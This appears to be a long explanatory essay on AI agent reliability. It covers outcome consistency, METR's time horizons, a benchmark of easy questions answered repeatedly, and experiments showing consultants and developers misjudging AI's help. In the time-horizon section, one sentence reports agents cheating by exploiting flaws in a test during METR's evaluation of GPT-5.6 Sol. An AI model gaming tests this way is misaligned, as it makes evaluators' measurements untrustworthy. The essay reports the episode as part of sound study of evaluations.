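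But a consistency score of 0.96 may not be good enough. An agent that handles a million requests with 99% accuracy makes 10,000 mistakes, possibly without anyone knowing where they are. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that for agents working alone in high-stakes settings, reliability remains a separate concern until accuracy reaches 99.9% to 99.999%, or 1,000 to 10 mistakes per million requests. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that accuracy.

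They also consider whether reliability is already improving fast enough. They reject a straight-line projection from the results in their earlier draft, which would reach 100% in three years, because they expect the step from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%.

Another objection is that people sometimes want an agent to vary. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be consistent but useless, and an agent that tries different approaches may find a better one. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can change the weights or leave out a measure they don't want. This is reasonable, but it means the overall score depends on which measures are included and how they are weighted. By default, one ninth of the score measures how consistently an agent takes the same path, which may not matter to a user who only cares about the result.

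The evidence also comes from only two tests, each with a single scaffold. The researchers acknowledge this and plan to add coding scaffolds such as Claude Code and Codex. The limitation is serious because one model's success rate at repairing software nearly doubled in a different scaffold. There are only 26 airline tasks, so each counts for almost four percentage points. The researchers warn on the project's *Key Findings* page that an agent's scores on one kind of task may be a misleading guide to its performance on another.

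### Time horizons at 50% and 80% success

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has measured rapid progress in the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks and has an agent attempt each task six times. It then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the human times at which the predicted chance of success is 50% and 80%. Neither is the time the agent itself spends working, which is usually much shorter.

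*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reported in 2025 that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles faster, roughly every 3.6 months.

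METR finds very similar trends for the 50% and 80% horizons. If agents were becoming more capable without becoming more reliable, the 80% horizon should fall further and further behind. GPT-4, from March 2023, had horizons of about five minutes at 50% and one minute at 80%. GPT-5, from August 2025, reached 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Both horizons grew by a factor of roughly 25. In its original paper, METR says the growth appears to come mainly from greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

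A simple probability model shows why fewer mistakes would have this effect. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, it has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps in a row. Halving its error rate, from 1% to 0.5% per step, doubles the number of steps it has a 50% chance of completing, to 138.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could put the horizons themselves off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the result also depended heavily on how the testers treated runs in which the agent cheated by exploiting flaws in the test.

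The same multiple of human time can also mean a large or small increase in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-5's 80% horizon was still within the 2-to-30-minute range, so some of the horizon's growth required little improvement in ability.

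### How both results can be right

METR measures whether agents succeed, while outcome consistency measures whether they get the same result each time. METR's curve can be written as

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵇ)

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's two horizons imply a *b* of about 0.81. The table applies this curve to a task of fixed length as the horizon grows, assuming that *b* stays the same and that all tasks of that length are equally hard.

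| 50% horizon compared with the task | Success rate | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 1/32 as long | 6% | 0.79 |
| 1/4 as long | 24% | 0.26 |
| Equal | 50% | 0 |
| 4 times as long | 76% | 0.26 |
| 32 times as long | 94% | 0.79 |

A researcher who compared only the top and bottom rows could correctly report that the success rate rose from 6% to 94% while consistency was the same in both.

Real tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, so consistency would stay above zero. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its outcome consistency on these tasks was therefore at least about two thirds, even though its average success rate was close to 50%.

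The same curve helps explain why an agent with a long horizon can still be unsuitable for working alone. Extrapolating it to a 99% success rate would give GPT-5 a horizon of only about 30 seconds, which suggests how much shorter the tasks might have to be. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

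On this curve, cutting the failure rate on a task from 10% to 1% requires a horizon about 19 times as long, and cutting it from 1% to 0.1% requires a further increase of about 17 times. This fits the Princeton researchers' expectation that each such step is about as hard as the last. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, each step would take about 15 months. That would be slower than the straight line to 100% but still substantial progress, and it conflicts with the idea that better models do not become more dependable on a given task.

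METR's tasks are also mostly software problems with clear instructions and automatic checks. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. Its November update added tasks that require judgement, and the models did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor, one of the Princeton researchers, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results. The results fit his own study, in which reliability improved less on open-ended questions than in the structured airline setting.

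Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on METR's measurements with figures from inside AI companies. At 80% success, the forecasts gave horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figures and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a good reason not to apply a horizon measured on tidy software problems to ordinary work. It does not show that METR measured its own tasks incorrectly, because the comparison mixes different kinds of tasks.

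METR's horizons are good evidence that agents have become more likely to succeed on a given software task. They also do not measure whether an agent copes with a paraphrase or can detect its own failures, so they do not contradict the Princeton findings about paraphrases and discrimination. Users may not notice the higher success rate if they give each better model longer tasks. Someone who gave GPT-5 25-minute tasks, and now gives two-hour tasks to a model with an 80% horizon of two hours, will again see one failure in five.

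## Easy questions that must be answered correctly every time

An AI model that can solve difficult mathematics problems may still miscount the mugs in a picture. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how often leading models fail such simple tasks. The test, from Google DeepMind, has 544 short questions that typically take a person about a minute. Eighteen models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic attempted every question six times. They gave a single answer each time, without tools or a scaffold, so the results describe the language model inside an agent rather than a whole agent.

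### One question in four versions

The questions form 136 families, each with a seed question and three variants that test the same skill with different details. In one family's seed question, the model sees a picture of a sentence in coloured letters and has to name the colour of the second letter in every word. In the variants, which use new pictures, it has to name the colours of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, every vowel in a phrase, and the second consonant of each word on a whiteboard. For the neon sign, the correct answer is green, yellow, white, blue, blue.

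Variants, unlike paraphrases, can have different correct answers, so a model that fails only the whiteboard question has not contradicted itself. That question may also be slightly harder, since the model first has to work out which letters are consonants. The 12 best models did about equally well on seeds and variants overall, but the four questions in a family may differ in difficulty.

### Sixteen correct answers out of sixteen

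The main measure, family pass^4, is the probability that a model gives 16 correct answers in 16 attempts, four at each question in the family. If the model got question *j* right in *c*ⱼ of its six attempts, the estimate for the family is

family pass^4 = Πⱼ [C(*c*ⱼ, 4) / C(6, 4)]

where the product runs over the four questions and C(*a*, *b*) is again the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. A question that the model got right all six times contributes a factor of 1. Five correct answers give a factor of 1/3, four give 1/15, and three or fewer give zero. One mistake in 24 attempts therefore cuts a family's score from 1 to 1/3, and one question that the model always gets wrong cuts it to zero. The model's overall score is the average over all families.

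Kelly and colleagues compare this with family pass@4, the probability that at least one of the 16 answers is correct. The table shows the five best models, the best Anthropic model and the weakest of the 18 models. The middle columns treat each question separately.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | family pass@4 | family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 100% | 92.4% |
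| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 100% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 100% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 100% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The five best models average 85.8% on family pass^4. Kelly and colleagues take the contrast with family pass@4 as evidence that leading models rarely fail for lack of ability, but apply it inconsistently. However, family pass@4 is very easy to score well on, since a model that always solved one of the four questions and always failed the other three would score 100%.

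The ordinary pass@4 is a better test of this claim, because it requires a correct answer to each question. GPT-6.2 Astra's pass@4 and pass^4 are almost equal, so its results hardly vary between attempts. Its scores are consistent with it getting about 11 questions wrong all six times, which would account for 66 of its 73 wrong answers. It can name the colours of letters or count objects in most pictures, but it fails every time on certain pictures, so retrying would not help.

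The other models vary more. On average across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 comes from questions that a model always got wrong, and the other half from questions that it got right only sometimes. The inconsistency that Kelly and colleagues describe is real, but it explains only part of the shortfall.

A model may still get a question wrong after answering it correctly in every test. At the usual 95% confidence level, six correct answers in six attempts are compatible with a success rate as low as 61%.

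Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, tests models on every problem up to a given size instead of a sample. The "zero-error horizon" is the largest size up to which a model makes no errors. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from 2025, correctly multiplied all pairs of numbers up to 126 without writing out its reasoning, but answered 10,314 instead of 10,414 for 127 × 82. The horizon can distinguish models with the same average accuracy. Two Alibaba models both got 98.6% of products up to 99 × 99 right, but the smaller one made its first error at 34 and the larger one at 43. However, the check covers only one wording of the request, and another model had horizons between 26 and 43 across five wordings.

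### Errors that keep returning to the same questions

Like pass^k, family pass^4 depends on how a model's errors are distributed. For a model that is right 97% of the time, three simple patterns give very different scores:

| Pattern of errors | Expected family pass^4 |
|---|---|
| Any attempt can fail, independently of the others | 0.97¹⁶ = 61% |
| The same 3% of questions always fail, scattered over the families at random | 0.97⁴ = 89% |
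| The same 3% of families always fail | 97% |

The five best models average 96.9% accuracy. At that accuracy, their measured 85.8% is far above the result expected if errors were independent, and slightly below the result expected if errors always fell on the same questions, scattered across families. Their errors therefore mostly fall on certain questions, but those questions are not concentrated in certain families.

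Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any error had only one question wrong. A model that lacked a skill altogether, such as naming the colours of letters, should fail several questions in the same family. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, compared with the 77.4% it would have scored if its results on the four questions in a family were unrelated.

Different models also tend to get the same question wrong. In one family of four questions about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same variant. That variant had 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, compared with 11 wrong answers for the other three questions combined. Having a second model check the first would help less on such a question than the models' separate error rates suggest.

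Something about that variant evidently misleads models, but a shared failure could also mean that the official answer is wrong or the question is unclear. The researchers checked for ambiguity, wrong answers and similar problems, and dropped 115 of 251 families. Claude Fable 5.2 then reviewed the remaining failures and flagged only 3% as possibly correct. That is reassuring, though a model's opinion is weaker evidence for pictures that models tend to misread. People outside the question-writing team answered only the seed questions, so nobody measured how easy the variants are for people.

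A few faulty questions would matter most for the best models. If three of the 11 or so questions that GPT-6.2 Astra always failed had wrong official answers, and each was the only problem in its family, correcting them would raise its score by 2.2 points.

Even on arithmetic problems with clear right answers, a model's errors can be concentrated in a few versions of a problem. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested three small models on school problems whose names and numbers can be changed, like those of Mirzadeh and colleagues. They generated about 100,000 versions of each problem. In one problem, a juggler has 168 balls, half of them golf balls, and some fraction of the golf balls are blue. When the fraction was 2/7, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b repeatedly calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. Versions with that fraction accounted for 82% of its errors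 on the problem.

These errors remained when Kim and colleagues took a majority vote among many answers. They made up a larger share of the errors that were left, because voting removed the scattered errors but not those that the model made most of the time.

### What more reasoning can fix

Most wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam come from misreading a picture. Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 classify the errors, and it attributed 73% to visual perception. A second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, attributed 72%. In Claude's classification, the most common visual errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Models repeatedly had trouble with partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched on a ring. In 40% of the cases where a model failed a question, its answer was off by one or had a single wrong element.

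The 73% partly reflects the test's content, since 58% of the questions include a picture. It also reflects weak models more than strong ones, because the two lowest-scoring models produced a third of all the wrong answers. But the best models do worse on questions with pictures too. Even GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the smallest gap of the 18 models, scored 8 points lower on family pass^4 for questions with pictures than for those without.

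People and models found different kinds of questions difficult, which is a clear example of jaggedness. Four people answered each candidate seed with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. They were most accurate on vision questions (84%) and least accurate on mathematics and symbol manipulation (76%). On the seeds in the final test, the models averaged 83% on vision and 98% on mathematics and symbol manipulation. Only the order of the categories is comparable, because the people answered 315 seeds and the final test kept 136.

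On the 136 seeds in the final test, people's single answers were correct 90.8% of the time, so "easy" does not mean that people always get these questions right. The 12 best models all had a higher pass@1 on the test as a whole. People probably made many of their mistakes through carelessness and could have corrected them on a second look, but nobody in the study repeated a question.

Many models let users choose how much reasoning the model writes before it answers. The next table compares family pass^4 at low effort and at the highest effort tested.

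| Model | Mathematics and symbols, low | Mathematics and symbols, highest | Vision, low | Vision, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 57.2% | 98.3% | 83.7% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57.2% | 96.0% | 84.3% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.1% | 97.5% | 66.8% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 95.8% | 97.5% | 81.8% | 77.3% |

More reasoning greatly improved three of the models' results on mathematics and symbols. The changes on vision questions are small enough to be due to chance, since there are only 51 vision families. A plausible reason for the difference is that a model can write out each step when it sorts a list or reverses a word, and so find mistakes. But if it has missed a half-hidden key in a picture, writing more about the picture may not reveal the key.

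Gemini 4 Neon seems to be an exception on mathematics, but "low" effort means different things for different models. At low effort, Neon wrote an average of 787 tokens of reasoning, while Carbon wrote only 29. Neon's 787 tokens were probably already enough for simple questions, and raising its average to almost 10,000 added little.

More reasoning mainly made GPT-6.2 Astra more consistent across attempts. The share of questions it answered correctly at least once in four attempts (pass@4) was 97.9% at both reasoning settings, while the share it answered correctly all four times (pass^4) rose from 90.7% to 97.5%.

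### Questions chosen because models had failed them

The scores do not estimate how often models fail on ordinary easy questions, because the researchers kept a seed only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They applied a similar rule to the variants, with two more models. When they could choose which variant to drop from a family, they dropped the one that was easiest for the models.

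A hypothetical example shows how much such a rule can raise the failure rate. Suppose the researchers write 1,000 questions, and each model answers 900 of them correctly 99.9% of the time and the other 100 correctly 80% of the time. The average failure rate is 2.1%. If five models attempt each question four times, about 18 of the reliable questions and 99 of the difficult ones would produce at least one error. If the researchers keep only those questions, the same models would fail on them 17% of the time, eight times as often as on the original set.

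The effect should be weaker for newer models, whose errors may be on different questions. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers finished collecting questions. Selection may also exaggerate progress, since it puts the older models used to choose the questions at a disadvantage. GPT-5.5, one of those models, scored 51.7% on family pass^4. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which wasn't used in the selection, scored 54.2%, and its successor GPT-6.2 Sol scored 86.9%, so much of the improvement is probably real.

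Testers can search for failures and still estimate the ordinary failure rate if they know how much the search distorts their sample. Kim and colleagues start with random versions of a problem, see which names and numbers appear in the failures, and test those more often. They then weight each result to undo the distortion. If a fraction normally appears in one version out of 20 but they put it in half of their tests, each failure with that fraction counts as a tenth of a failure. In the best case, random testing needed 156 times as many answers as this method to give an equally precise estimate.

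Kelly and colleagues cannot apply such a correction, because nobody knows how often questions like theirs come up in ordinary use. The test is also likely to stay focused on failures, because it launched with $50,000 in prizes for people who find more tasks that leading models fail (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

Selection can make difficult questions more common in the test, but it does not explain why a model answers the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. The leading models can usually answer these questions, which people consider simple, but they do not do so every time.

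### From single answers to agents

An agent with tools might avoid some of these errors by enlarging part of a picture or sorting a list with a short program. Sato points out that tools don't remove the problem completely, since a model may treat a calculation as too simple to need a calculator and then get it wrong.

An agent may also have to make many such judgements in one run. The concentration of errors, which helps models on family pass^4, helps less here. Family pass^4 covers four attempts at each of four questions, so there are only four questions that a model might consistently get wrong. An agent that reads 16 unrelated pictures could meet one that it always misreads at any of the 16. If the chance of that were 3% for each picture, the agent would read all of them correctly only 61% of the time, the same as if its errors were random. Ordinary screenshots and charts are probably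 easier than pictures chosen because models had failed on them, so the real figure may well be higher.

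## Consultants and programmers who misjudged what AI could do

Someone who has watched a model solve a difficult mathematics problem will probably assume it can also count the keys on a ring. People often use guesses like this to decide what to hand over to AI, and several experiments have compared them with the actual results.

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) worked with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy. About half invented a shoe for a neglected market and planned its launch in 18 tasks, from listing ideas to drafting a press release. The others studied a company's brands and told its chief executive which had the most potential for growth.

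The researchers randomly divided each half into three groups. One worked without AI, one used GPT-4 as it was in April 2023, and one used GPT-4 and also received videos and documents about writing good prompts. The consultants had reason to try hard because their results could affect their bonuses.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe: tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
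| Shoe: quality (1 to 10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe: minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brands: right recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brands: minutes taken | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brands: coherence (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

With GPT-4, the consultants completed more of the shoe tasks, worked faster and got better marks. On the brand case they also finished sooner, but they were wrong more often. The groups were assigned at random, so they should have been about equally able. The results suggest that at least 29% of those who would have solved the case alone got it wrong with GPT-4 and the prompting advice. The advice may have made things worse, though the gap between 71% correct without it and 60% with it could be chance.

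A manager would have had trouble spotting the bad recommendations. Graders who didn't know the right answer rated how coherent and persuasive each recommendation was. By the researchers' estimates, wrong recommendations written with GPT-4 scored about 7 out of 10 on average, while right ones written without it scored about 6.

### The jagged frontier

Dell'Acqua and colleagues introduced the phrase "jagged technological frontier" to describe this pattern. In their drawing, a smooth dashed line connects tasks that people find about equally hard, and a jagged line marks the limit of what AI does well. The jagged line crosses the smooth one repeatedly, so two tasks that look equally hard to a consultant can lie on opposite sides of the jagged line. The drawing doesn't plot measured data.

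A task is inside this frontier if AI improves people's work on it and outside if AI makes their work worse, so the frontier depends partly on the users. GPT-4 tended to reach the wrong conclusion about the brands when given all the materials, but most consultants who used it found the right answer. Humanity's First Exam instead measured the jaggedness of models working alone.

The researchers had to build the task outside the frontier, starting from the kind of business case that BCG uses in job interviews. They wanted a case that GPT-4 could not solve if a consultant simply pasted in the instructions. It included a spreadsheet that looked complete, but interviews with company insiders contained details that changed what the numbers meant. The team tested and revised the tasks several times before the experiment began.

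GPT-4 therefore struggled with the case by design. The study found that professionals repeated its error on work they knew well, even though they were free to ignore it. One specially built case can't show how much of a consultant's ordinary work lay outside the frontier.

The experiment also doesn't show that seeing GPT-4 do well on one task made people careless on another. The consultants who worked on the brands never did the shoe tasks.

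Unlike the brand case, the shoe tasks had no right answer, so the business students who marked them may have been impressed by GPT-4's fluent prose. Dell'Acqua and colleagues checked this by having shoe designers mark all 18 tasks again without knowing who had used AI. The designers found an even larger benefit from AI, which makes it unlikely that the students had simply mistaken good writing for good ideas.

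The experiment is also old. Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who published the final version in 2026, write that a task may move inside the frontier when a new model comes out. The brand case may well have moved inside it by now.

### What people infer from one answer

The BCG results show what consultants did with GPT-4, but not what they expected of it. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured expectations directly. The researchers asked people online how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed them how the model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. The change in a person's estimate shows how far they generalise from one question to the other.

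The questions came from 79 sets, covering subjects such as law, chemistry and logical puzzles. For most random pairs, people didn't change their estimate. They can't judge arithmetic skill from a correct answer about a television sitcom, for instance. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and used more of those pairs as the survey went on. They collected 18,972 examples.

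People's inferences were fairly predictable. BERT scored 0.81 at distinguishing pairs that changed people's minds from pairs that didn't, compared with 0.5 for chance. Its predictions also suggest that people are more likely to change their estimates after a wrong answer (46% on average) than after a right one (32%).

People's inferences from one answer to another sometimes failed badly with Llama-2 70B, a large open model of the time. After seeing it work out an economic quantity correctly, people became more confident that it could do a piece of basic arithmetic, which it got wrong. It answered a question about Hume's theory of morality but couldn't say which was clearly wrong, stabbing someone or taking away a child's games as a punishment. It tracked the players' positions in one football puzzle but failed at another with almost the same wording.

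Such mistakes can make a more capable model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that never fail at arithmetic. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who sees that the first model is limited gives it only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. The same user may assume that the second model is good at all mathematics and give it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, in which case it gets a third of them wrong.

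### Whether better models mislead people more

Vafa and colleagues also tested whether this happens with real models. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one costs *α*. If a user thinks the model has a probability *b* of being right, using it pays off on average when *b* is at least *α*(1 − *b*), which means

*b* ≥ *α* / (1 + *α*)

If *α* is 1, the user should rely on the model whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If *α* is 99, which might suit medical advice, the user should be 99% sure the model is right before relying on it.

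The researchers then scored how well people's expectations matched each model's results. If *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, each question contributes

*y* × *b* + *α* × (1 − *y*) × (1 − *b*)

This rewards confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones. The score is the average of these contributions divided by the highest average possible for that model. The table shows three of the eight models, from the weakest to the strongest.

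| Model | 50% sure | 90% sure | 95% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models when the penalty for mistakes was small and the worst when it was very large. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

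In the last column, where *α* = 99, the score depends almost entirely on how confident people were about the questions that the model got wrong. Dividing by the highest possible average removes most of the effect of how many such questions there were, so the column doesn't show that GPT-4 made more mistakes. The scores imply that people gave each model a little over a 60% chance of getting these questions right, with slightly more confidence in GPT-4. A user might still meet fewer serious errors with GPT-4 than with Alpaca, because GPT-4 is wrong less often.

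A better model would produce more misplaced confidence because of how the researchers estimated expectations. The survey never named a model, so the estimates depended only on the questions and on whether the first answer was right. GPT-4 gave more right answers, which raised expectations for other questions, including those it would fail. The difference in the last column is only 0.013, from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the estimates of people's beliefs come from BERT. The evidence for how people generalise is much stronger than the evidence that GPT-4 was the worst choice for high stakes.

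### Why human expertise is a poor guide

A person who succeeds at a hard task can probably do easier ones too. Suppose 60 of 100 job applicants can do basic arithmetic, and 20 can analyse a company's finances. All 20 can also do arithmetic. An interviewer who sees an applicant analyse the finances correctly can raise the estimated chance that this applicant can do arithmetic from 60% to 100%.

Interviewers can learn a lot from one hard case because people usually learn simple skills before the difficult ones that build on them. BCG chooses people partly by how well they handle cases like the one about the brands, then gives them many other kinds of work. But a model can learn both simple and difficult skills from examples in its training data, and it may have seen many more good examples of the hard task than of the simple one. If the two abilities were unrelated across models, the chance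 of correct arithmetic would stay at 60% even after a correct financial analysis.

Experts have a particularly clear sense of which tasks in their field are hard for people, and may judge AI by it. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found in laboratory experiments that this way of judging distorts people's beliefs about AI. They hypothesise that people read too much into an AI's failures at tasks humans find easy and its successes at tasks humans find hard. This can also make people too pessimistic, since a model that fails at an easy task may still be very good at the job they need done.

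People also seem slow to stop assuming that an AI has one general level of ability. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence against this. They never fully learned its separate strengths and weaknesses.

Training methods may add to the problem. Dell'Acqua and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who thinks models improve especially fast near tasks whose answers a computer can check, because developers can train models on those tasks automatically. Whether a computer can check an answer has little to do with how hard people find the question. Models' abilities still correlate to some extent, and researchers can estimate how much, but the correlations may differ from the ones people are used to seeing in each other.

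### Programmers who thought they were faster

Experienced programmers can misjudge AI even when they use it on their own projects and record their time. METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, tested this in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

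Each developer listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

METR also asked experts in machine learning and economics to predict the result, and paid them more for accurate predictions.

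| | Effect of AI on time taken | Time for a task that takes two hours without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 1 h 31 min |
| 54 machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 1 h 14 min |
| 34 economics experts' forecast | 39% less | 1 h 13 min |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20% less | 1 h 36 min |
| Measured result | 19% more | 2 h 23 min |

The developers were good at judging which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. They misjudged only the difference that AI made, and their estimate of it barely changed after months of work, even though the measured times came from their own records.

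One reason may be that nobody did the same task twice, so a developer who finished a task with AI never saw how long it would have taken without it. Screen recordings showed that when the developers could use AI, they spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its work. Some of them said this took less effort, and a task that takes less effort may feel shorter.

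*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) found a similar error in short tasks. People expected AI to save them an average of 68.5 seconds per task. It saved 26 seconds on difficult tasks and made no detectable difference on easy ones, where asking for help apparently took about as long as doing the work.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed. The developers expected too much of AI. They also knew their projects extremely well, which left less for it to add. The projects were large and complex, and much of what developers needed to know about them was not written down. The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. The trial had only 16 developers, too few to establish how much each factor contributed.

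The size of the slowdown is also uncertain. METR's confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% more time, so the true effect in this group may have been close to zero. Even if it was only 2%, the developers' estimate after the trial would be off by 22 percentage points. METR (2025) was therefore much more confident that people are bad at estimating the speedup from AI than that AI slows developers down. Becker and colleagues also warn against applying the slowdown to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might save a lot of time.

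### Developers who didn't want to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools such as Claude Code and Codex, and the estimates changed from a slowdown to a speedup. METR (2026) reported results from more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial. For those ten, AI reduced the time taken by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, it reduced the time by an estimated 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

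Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than these estimates. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

For example, a developer might have ten tasks. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, and the other two take two hours each with AI and 20 without. AI would reduce her total from 56 hours to 20, or by 64%, but if she submitted only the first eight tasks, the trial would find no effect.

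METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Some developers ran several agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was running, so it was hard to measure how long a task had taken. METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much.

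Company data also suggest that AI now speeds up programming. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that both AI assistants and agents raised coding productivity. The firms' software output rose less, partly because colleagues took longer to review the code and asked for changes more often. A programmer who judges an agent by how quickly it produces code could easily overlook this extra work.

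The second trial doesn't show whether developers have become better at estimating the effect. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found a median self-reported speedup of three times, or 67% less time. Asked about the value of their work instead of its speed, respondents gave median answers of between 1.4 and 2 times. People can do many more small jobs with AI without those jobs being worth much.

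The survey and the trial covered different people and tasks, so the gap between their results doesn't measure an error. But METR found reasons to doubt the largest claims. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. METR could look at published work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

### Learning from practice

In METR's survey, people who had used AI tools for longer reported larger gains. They may have learned from experience where the frontier lies, and so which tasks to give AI. But people who benefit more are also more likely to keep using AI, and the gains are again their own estimates. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR leans towards thinking its staff were more realistic than the others, though they may have overcorrected.

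The first trial offers little evidence that practice quickly makes people faster. Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of using Cursor, and developers who had used it before the trial slowed down about as much as those who had not. The trial does not show whether hundreds of hours would help.

People can only learn from practice when they notice their errors. A programmer whose code fails a test learns at once that the agent made a mistake. The consultants who recommended the wrong brand got a well-written report and no sign that anything was wrong, so doing 20 more cases like it might only have made them more confident. Developers who want to know whether AI saves them time would have to do some similar tasks without it, which many no longer want to do.

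The variation between runs makes learning even slower. A user would need to see 14 successes in a row to rule out a 20% failure rate with 95% confidence. For a weekly task, that would take more than three months, and the user would have to start again for each sufficiently different task.

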